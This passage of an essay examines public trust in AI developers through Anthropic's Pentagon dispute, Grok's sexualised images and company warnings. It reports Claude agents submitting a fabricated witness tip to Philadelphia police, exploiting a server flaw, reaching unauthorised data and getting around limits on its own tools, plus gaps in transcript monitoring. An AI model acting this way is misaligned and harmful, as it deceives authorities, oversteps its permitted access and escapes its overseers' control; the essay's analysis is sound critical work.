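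Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August, finding that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the label under the other law, a 2018 act on supply chain security, by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because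 in three major cases since 2018 that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's refusal fits the definition of a costly signal well. A developer that did not care how the military used its model would have had no reason to give up the contract. Hegseth announced the penalty two days before Anthropic answered. In court, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

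Those figures are the company's own, and large losses helped its case. But in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers on 5 March that the label left the vast majority of them unaffected. Both claims could be true, since the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's public order, though each suited the audience Anthropic was addressing.

Anthropic may not have expected the government to carry out its threats. Amodei (2026) pointed out in his refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that the two threats contradicted each other, because one labelled Anthropic a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He added that no American company had ever received that label. The two sides were still exchanging drafts on 4 March, when the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote, "I think we are very close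 here." The first refusal could therefore have been partly a bargaining position. Anthropic's conduct after 27 February is better evidence of principle, because the company kept both limits once the penalty was real.

How much the refusal shows about Anthropic also depends on the terms it turned down. In Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, Jeremy Lewin, a senior official, says that Anthropic rejected the same compromise that OpenAI and xAI accepted. If he is right, Anthropic gave up the contract over the wording of limits that its rivals said they shared.

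The contract wording did matter for surveillance. Amodei had argued that the government could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a contract allowing all lawful uses might allow this too. The contract language that OpenAI first published did not mention purchased data, but on 2 March the company announced an addition that ruled out using such data to monitor Americans. OpenAI evidently thought the point worth settling, although it said that the Pentagon had never planned such surveillance.

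### Whether the refusal paid for itself

Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off* suggests that the lost $200 million may be Silicon Valley's best marketing expense in years. If Anthropic foresaw this, the refusal is much weaker evidence of good intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an indifferent company would lose 10 by refusing. It would accept the Pentagon's terms if it expected the publicity to bring in customers worth 3, but refuse if it expected customers worth 12. In the second case, outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a principled company.

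In a Pentagon memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its own public relations.

The main problem with the commercial reading is that Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, while the quickest visible gain was in downloads of a free consumer app. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the government's measures, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". It would be strange for a company interested only in money to risk its main market for popularity in a smaller one. The refusal may still have helped Anthropic commercially. Digiday cites purchasing data from the payments company Ramp, in which 56% of organisations that paid for generative AI in March 2026 used Anthropic, up from 29% a year before. But most of that year came before the dispute, so the increase is weak evidence that the refusal helped.

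Even if the refusal eventually made money, that would not show that Anthropic refused for the money. Its motive depends on what its executives expected on 26 February, and they could have noticed that the company's principles were popular and still held them sincerely.

### What happened to downloads and opinion

The next table combines download estimates from Similarweb with scores from Pulsar, a company that analyses online conversation. Digiday reported both. Pulsar tracked the conversation from 20 February to 4 March. Its scores run up to 100, and higher scores mean a more positive tone.

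| Measure | Anthropic / Claude | OpenAI / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| App downloads on 1 March | 185,510 | 312,210 |
| Change from the day before | +69% | +4% |
| Sentiment before OpenAI's deal | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| Sentiment after it | 63.9 | 49.3 |

Claude also reached first place among free apps on Apple's US chart that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT. In the same period, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295%, to nearly four times their previous level. The percentage alone does not show how many people left. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes the app on a given day, the rise would mean that nearly four in 10,000 did.

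OpenAI lost 6.2 points of sentiment and Anthropic gained 2.7, so OpenAI's fall accounts for about 70% of the increase in the gap between them. Reeder and Brewer's theory would predict this if people saw the two decisions as tests of integrity, because a bad act counts for more than a good one when people judge honesty. OpenAI had responded mainly by pointing to its technical safeguards, but good engineering does little to reassure people who doubt a company's motives.

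Simpler explanations exist, however. Far more people use ChatGPT than Claude, so more ChatGPT users had a reason to complain. Pulsar measured what people said online, where a fairly small number of angry users can change the tone. Its scores also combine every reason for praise or blame, so they can't show whether opinions of either company's integrity changed.

Some of the anger was about party politics. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people who called for a boycott also cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump fundraising group. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left" company. Some of his opponents may have installed Claude mainly to protest against him.

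Claude was already gaining users before Hegseth issued his ultimatum on 24 February. It stood 131st on Apple's chart on 30 January and spent most of February in the top 20, so new products, advertising or earlier news coverage must explain much of that climb. Axios mentions several successful product launches, but mainly in connection with business customers. The one-day jump of 69% is harder to attribute to any of these, because it came just after the ban and OpenAI's deal. It is good evidence that the dispute brought Claude new users, but many of them may just have been curious about a chatbot in the news.

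### Fifteenth place, and a public that had barely noticed

Anthropic ranked 15th in the 2026 Harris Poll, 53 places above OpenAI. The poll ran in February and March, so some people rated Anthropic before the refusal and others after it. Because the ranking combines both groups, it can't show whether the dispute improved the company's reputation. Separate averages for each group would be much more informative.

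Axios reports that Anthropic's score in the ranking differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats, compared with 12 points for OpenAI. The gap should have been much larger if Anthropic had come 15th mainly because Trump's opponents rewarded it. Its good reputation therefore probably has another source, even if partisanship explains some of the uninstalls.

Even after weeks of news about the ban, most Americans in Morning Consult's tracking had no opinion of Anthropic. Its high rating in the Harris Poll therefore probably came from a minority who already followed technology.

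Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, but 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even when the government disagrees. A smaller majority, 53%, said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some people apparently think a company has a duty to set limits but are less sure that it may enforce them against the government.

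Two weeks later, nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Voters were judging who was right, and they could side with Anthropic because they disliked Hegseth or feared surveillance, without trusting the company to do anything else. Despite this support, about three-quarters of young Americans in an August survey did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI.

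### A supplier that can say no

The Pentagon worried that a very capable supplier had aims of its own, not that Claude was a bad product. When Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe or insecure. If the government takes the public's place in the formula from the first section, the dispute is a case of low b, where more competence can make matters worse.

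Michael warned in his memorandum that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the case that identify this as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

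The majority in the Washington appeals court accepted the government's argument. The judges wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does, regardless of its reasons. Anthropic trains its restrictions into each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon can't use an old version indefinitely. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

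Judge Lin had found much less risk. Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model already running on military systems. Its two limits existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means to enforce them. The Pentagon could also test every new version before using it. The government cited an incident in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

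Lin concluded that the government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not "trust" the company, and that this distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism. She also doubted that the government's fear was genuine. Michael had kept negotiating after he called the company a threat, and by April several agencies were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos.

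Anthropic's admirers among the public and its critics in government drew much the same conclusion from the refusal: the company would keep to its principles even when doing so was very expensive. This reassured people who feared mass surveillance and alarmed officials who might one day need Claude for something Anthropic disliked. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, integrity requires principles that the truster finds acceptable, so an expensive refusal can convince everyone that a company means what it says and still leave them divided over whether to trust it.

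The government's argument is strongest as a point about accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, said that a company embedded in military systems can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier with worse principles than Anthropic's could use the same power, and voters could not remove that supplier. This justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with, but it does not by itself justify a ban on other business between Anthropic and military contractors. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, also thought that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May,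 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### Wrong in principle, or not reliable enough

Amodei gave a moral reason for one limit and cited the current state of the technology for the other. He said that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

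The two reasons partly overlap. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a technical objection to surveillance. Amodei objected that autonomous weapons lacked proper oversight, which better software alone would not supply. Still, a much more reliable model would remove most of the objection to autonomous weapons, while the objection to surveillance would remain and could become more pressing, because a better model would make surveillance more effective.

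The two reasons are also evidence of different things. Refusing to help with surveillance shows something about a company's principles. When a company tells a willing buyer that its product isn't good enough, the statement is more believable than an advertisement because it costs the company a sale. People might see the company as honest and good at judging its product's limits, but think less of the product. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported a similar reaction, in which the stand was helping Anthropic against its rivals but also spreading the suspicion that chatbots aren't capable enough for war. Some experts in the article blamed years of industry marketing for persuading the government that they are.

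Two of the appeals judges raised a related doubt at the hearing, but as a reason to remove Claude. Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government had already conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such AI model, so the same objection would apply equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

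The opinion polls did not distinguish between the two reasons. Someone who sided with Anthropic might have thought that surveillance was wrong or that an AI-controlled weapon would shoot the wrong person. Pollsters could separate these by giving some respondents only the first reason and others only the second, then asking everyone about the company's honesty and technical skill.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped the same week

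On 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The policy describes how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. In earlier versions, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version omits that commitment.

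*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency", and a later version widened this to cover any competitor about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards, promised a public report on risks every three to six months, and published a list of non-binding safety goals. But it had previously committed to protecting more dangerous future models from theft by foreign states, and it now only recommends this protection to the whole industry.

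Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company would let less careful rivals take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The old policy also gave the company a motive to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund find these arguments largely convincing and prefer an honest change to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because it had let them believe the pledge was binding.

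The change matters to judgments of both benevolence and competence. A company that withdraws a promise when it becomes inconvenient gives people a reason to doubt its integrity. The pledge had also addressed doubts about competence, because it committed Anthropic to a response if its engineers could not make a model safe. Williams and Freund note that under the new policy, the company could publish a report finding a model's risk unacceptably high and still release the model. People who mainly feared an accident therefore had more reason to worry about Anthropic that week, even as its reputation was improving.

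Digiday noticed the contrast and suggested that the public was responding to "the fight it can see". This is plausible because a dispute with the president makes an easier news story than a revised policy document, but Digiday did not measure how many people had heard of the revision. More than half of Americans were barely aware of the Pentagon dispute the day after Anthropic dropped the pledge, so very few can have known about the pledge.

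Masking differs from not knowing about the change. It would mean that people who admired the refusal went on to assume that Anthropic was also careful in training its models. The refusal gives little support for that assumption, because it shows that Anthropic would accept a large loss to prevent two uses of Claude, not that it can prevent accidents or would stop training to avoid one. Anthropic may see no inconsistency, because it could remain among the leading developers after losing a contract but might not after a long pause. The events of that week also fit a less charitable reading, that the company keeps its principles until they threaten its position in the race.

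A simple experiment could have tested whether the goodwill that Anthropic earned over surveillance was masking doubt about safety. Researchers could have told one group about the refusal and not told another, then asked both whether Anthropic would stop training a model it could not make safe. If the first group had been more confident, that would have shown masking.

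## Harm done by Claude and Grok, and how their makers responded

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was evidence of its principles, but not of its ability to control its models. In October 2026 the company published some evidence of how well it controlled them, much of it unflattering. At the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Outsiders could attribute the harm in either case to a lack of skill or a lack of care.

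### The false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

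The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide investigator. The police did not explain why it went to spam, but nothing suggests that Anthropic's precautions stopped the tip. The small amount of harm is therefore poor evidence that those precautions were good.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, reached data it should not have had, or got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

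Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because some had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot check most of the claim about minimal impact. Philadelphia is an exception because the police found the tip in their own records.

### What Anthropic could have known

The false tip came in the middle of a series of discoveries about Claude's behaviour in tests.

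| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude broke into three organisations' systems during tests | 12 |
| 9 September | Anthropic describes a fourth break-in | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

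All four break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the model did. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, dating from January. When Claude wrote to the police in July, Anthropic therefore already had a six-month-old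 record of a test that had gone wrong on a real system, but didn't know it.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each of those would need more than 70 years of full-time work, which helps explain how one bad form could go unnoticed. But Anthropic also chose to produce more activity than it could watch. The cybersecurity tests were connected to the internet by accident, whereas the exercise with random webpages evidently used live sites on purpose. Practising on copies of webpages would have prevented the tip, though it would probably have been more expensive and less realistic.

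The failure looks mainly like one of competence, since nobody at Anthropic stood to gain from a false murder tip. The company gave models access to live websites before it could monitor them properly, and the published account doesn't establish why. Engineers may have mistakenly thought the instructions were good enough. But if somebody asked for better monitoring and management chose speed instead, it was also a failure of care.

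Anthropic accepted that its model had misbehaved and said it was changing its training. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could monitor and control its agents. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article whose title means roughly "Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents", reports both responses. It also reports the company's admission that its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, was not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. The admission goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, because the company sells agents that do both.

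### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network. Users could post a photograph of someone with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would reply in public with the altered picture. Most of the requests targeted women and girls, some of them minors. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of such images an hour.

xAI had plenty of warning. In August 2025 it released a video tool with a "spicy" setting for sexual content, and a journalist at The Verge got topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift from it without asking for nudity. Anyone who combines a tool like that with other people's photographs can predict what some users will do. Claude's letter to the police is much harder to foresee.

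Around New Year, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls. Grok wrote it at a user's request, so it did not commit anyone at xAI to anything. People at the company first responded by blaming users. In Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X's safety team warns that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it.

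On 9 January xAI limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January the safety team announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. DW reported that X would also block users from generating such images in some places, which SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) describes as those where the images are illegal. The same day, Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He added that hostile prompts sometimes produced unexpected results, and that the company fixed these as bugs.

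Together, these statements blamed users, denied the worst charge and attributed the rest to technical error. The denial did not cover most of the pictures that people objected to, which showed their subjects in bikinis or transparent clothing.

### How people judge harmful side effects

The humiliation of women through xAI's image tool was presumably a side effect of something the company did want, such as a popular product. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) found that people readily call side effects intentional when they are bad.

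He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story about a company. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version is identical except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, across this story and a similar military one, participants gave 4.8 points of blame for harm and 1.4 points of praise for help. In 2018 the replication project Many Labs 2, with nearly 8,000 participants, also found that people saw the harm as much more intentional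 than the help.

This makes it harder to separate a mistake from a choice. People seem to have let the badness of the result change their view of what the company intended, instead of working out the intention first and then deciding how much to blame the company. On a more charitable reading, the two chairmen may really have revealed different things about themselves, since going ahead despite a known harm takes some willingness to do wrong and going ahead despite a known benefit does not.

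In both versions of Knobe's story, the chairman knew what would happen. Nobody had warned Anthropic's executives that Haiku would write to the Philadelphia police, so their case is different. xAI's case became more like the chairman's as complaints arrived and the company left the tool on. Knobe's result also suggests that developers will get little credit for good side effects. If an AI company speeds up medical research while pursuing revenue, people may attribute that to luck.

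### Blaming the algorithm

In both cases an AI did the harm rather than the company's staff, which may have made people more lenient toward the company. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This seems to be because they saw the algorithm as less prejudiced. People also praised companies less when an algorithm, rather than staff, reduced inequality.

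*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports similar leniency in eight experiments. Consumers judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm made a harmful error than when a person did. But they reacted more harshly if the algorithm had human features, learned from data, did subjective work or interacted with customers. All four conditions apply to Claude and Grok to some degree, so their makers should expect less leniency than a bank whose software miscalculates a fee.

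Another reason for caution is that most of the companies in this research used an algorithm, and researchers tested whether they could avoid blame by pointing to it, whereas Anthropic and xAI built theirs. A recruiter whose software turns out to be sexist can plausibly blame the supplier, but xAI has no supplier, which may be why X blamed its users.

Anthropic's word "persistence" describes the behaviour fairly, but it makes Claude sound like a stubborn employee. In three experiments reported in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found that people blamed an AI system more when they thought its harm was intentional. Describing a model's misconduct in terms of character could therefore lead people to place some blame on the model. It is unclear whether they would then blame Anthropic less, since people can blame both, and Anthropic was responsible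 for the training that produced the behaviour.

### When an error becomes a question of honesty

The Philadelphia police objected to the tip, but they criticized its timing most harshly, calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Of the 81 days before the police heard about the tip, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic couldn't have concealed a tip it didn't know about, so those 72 days are evidence of poor monitoring, and only the other nine bear on its honesty. Nine days is not long to confirm what happened and decide whom to tell, though a form that reads like a witness statement in a murder case might have justified a phone call the same afternoon.

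The police knew when the tip arrived and when Anthropic contacted them, but they had to rely on Anthropic for the date of discovery. People who trust the company will accept 28 September and conclude that its monitoring is weak, while those who don't may suspect that it knew earlier. The longer the total delay, the more the innocent explanation depends on the company's word, so a failure of competence can damage a reputation for integrity even if nobody lied.

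An earlier statement made this worse. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that its search of 481 million transcripts had found no cases "of similar or worse severity" beyond the four break-ins. Nineteen days later it found the tip. The September statement is consistent with the October cases, which Anthropic considers significantly less severe, but a reader who remembered it as "we looked everywhere and found nothing else" would feel misled.

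In Anthropic's favour, the police learned of the tip only because the company told them. The tip was in the police's spam, and they might never have found it. A developer that cared only about its image would have been tempted to keep quiet, so the disclosure is some evidence of integrity. The evidence is weaker because keeping quiet was risky. By October, Anthropic had already promised to let outsiders see its transcripts, regulators were asking questions, and former employees of AI companies were talking to legislators and the press. If the tip had come out some other way, the company would have looked far worse.

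Research on crisis communication supports organisations disclosing their own crises first. *Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) describes an experiment in which people found an organisation more credible when it revealed its crisis before anyone else did, and the crisis seemed less severe when they found the organisation more credible. Anthropic did this only in part. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes a police statement that refers to Anthropic's report as still to come, so some people heard about the tip from the police first.

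### When a permitted feature looks like a choice

xAI's problem was the reverse of Anthropic's. Everybody could see the images as Grok posted them, so the company couldn't plead ignorance for long. What mattered was what it did once it knew.

xAI probably reduced the number of images by restricting the tool to subscribers. It could also argue that people who have given payment details are easier to trace, and X later called the restriction an "extra layer of protection" in a statement reported by LexisNexis. But for five days, anyone who paid could still use a feature that the company knew people were abusing. A spokesman for the British prime minister said that the restriction simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On that view, xAI was like Knobe's chairman because it knew about the harm and carried on with something that brought in money.

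The fix of 14 January can support either interpretation. If xAI could block these edits for everyone within a fortnight of the outcry, it could presumably have done so before, so the earlier lack of a block looks like a decision. But The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block was not yet working, which suggests that xAI may have found the problem hard. A developer looks bad either way, because the faster it repairs a fault, the more skilled it seems and the less it seems to have cared beforehand.

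The extent of the fix is more informative. X blocked the generation of new images only where local law forbids them, which protects the company from prosecution. Somebody whose picture is being altered would prefer a rule based on consent. X went further with edits made through the Grok account, which it said it had blocked for everyone.

Kim and colleagues found that apology works better after a failure of competence, and denial after a failure of integrity. That would have favoured Anthropic's openness and, at least in the short term, Musk's denial. But Grok's pictures were public, while the people accused in the study could deny a private act that nobody else had witnessed.

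### What officials did

Officials' demands give some idea of how they classified each case. The Philadelphia police told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, which is what one asks of a company that lacks skill or attention. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met the company's representatives. The Trump administration responded by warning AI companies in general to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (The Business Times, 2026). OpenAI's agents had caused similar trouble in the same months. When rivals fail in the same way, the failure looks less like one firm's incompetence, although all of them may have been rushing.

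Grok drew a much harsher response. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within two days of the move to subscribers only. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the "avalanche" of images shocking, began investigating and urged xAI to act at once. The European Commission promised to assess X's changes carefully. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months later, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation, along with X's first quarterly report on how X handles suspected hate and terror content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X's moderation of such content has become faster but that serious concerns remain, so the regulator's doubts about X extend well beyond Grok.

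The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

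The inquiry began in the summer, before Anthropic found the false tip, so the tip can't have caused it. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't require it to prove bad intent. A practice can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important, even if the company believed what it said. The commission could therefore rule against a developer without deciding whether it was careless, dishonest or wrong, and the public might not learn why the company made the misleading claim.

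### What happened to public opinion

No published poll seems to have measured opinion of Anthropic both just before and just after its October report. Surveys from the following weeks can't show whether opinion changed, because each measured it only once.

The evidence on xAI is only slightly better. In spring 2026, xAI had the lowest net trust of the AI brands in Morning Consult's figures, and a fall after the scandal would not be surprising. But few Americans had any opinion of xAI. Many of those angry about the images probably blamed Grok, X or Musk, so a question about xAI would not measure their anger.

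YouGov nearly had the right measurement for Anthropic's case. On 25 September, two weeks before the report, it happened to ask Britons whether AI companies are able to control their models. Repeating that question in late October, alongside one about whether the companies promptly admit when something goes wrong, would have shown whether the public's judgment of competence or of benevolence had changed, at least for the industry as a whole.

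## Safety warnings, voluntary pledges and outside audits

Companies choose when to warn about their own models, sign a pledge or invite an auditor. They may do so partly for effect, so outsiders have to ask whether a careless or dishonest company would have done the same. This differs from incidents such as the false police tip and the thousands of sexualised images, which Anthropic and xAI did not choose as ways for the public to learn about them.

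### Models too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage of text, but released only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2019 nobody had much experience of how people would use such a program, though the delay looks excessive now because GPT-2 is weak by current standards.

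On 7 April 2026 Anthropic made a similar announcement about a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access only to a small group of partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the scheme.

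An announcement like this advertises the model's power as well as the company's caution. Sam Altman called the restriction "fear-based marketing", though Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping* points out that OpenAI soon restricted access to a new security tool of its own. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users debating whether Mythos was hype brought up GPT-2. Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company, argues more broadly in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* that leading companies exaggerate the danger, for example by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful. He thinks this has damaged trust in the whole field.

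Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months in advance. This is an argument for candour, because if the companies kept quiet about a danger, outsiders might learn of it only when something went wrong. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction on Mythos was necessary.

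A company's announcement that its model is too dangerous to sell is, on its own, poor evidence that the model is powerful, because a company with a mediocre model gives up few sales by withholding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the announcement brings publicity worth 3, and that withholding the model loses sales worth 1 if it is mediocre and 10 if it is outstanding. A company with a mediocre model then gains 2 overall, while one with an outstanding model loses 7 and will withhold it only if it cares enough about the harm this might prevent. So if outsiders can confirm in some other way that a model is powerful, withholding it is fairly good evidence that the company is cautious.

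Outsiders could confirm a good deal about Mythos, because the makers of the software could check the flaws. The evidence of caution is more mixed. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, at twice the price of its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests, on subjects like hacking and biology, to a weaker model. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, so the release is consistent with its warning. But the company gave up only nine weeks of general sales, and future customers had learned from the warning how good the product was.

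Anthropic also accepted that the new safeguards would sometimes send legitimate scientific or security work to the weaker model. That annoys customers who have paid for the stronger one, so accepting it is weak evidence that the company's caution was sincere, though fear of lawsuits could have led to the same decision.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". An employee who gives up a job to issue a warning has less to gain from advertising the product, so Coxon's warning is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's speech, though it doesn't show that Coxon is right.

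### How the public took the warnings

About half of Americans think that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings, and 26% call the warnings marketing. The figures come from a mid-September Politico poll of 2,064 adults, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

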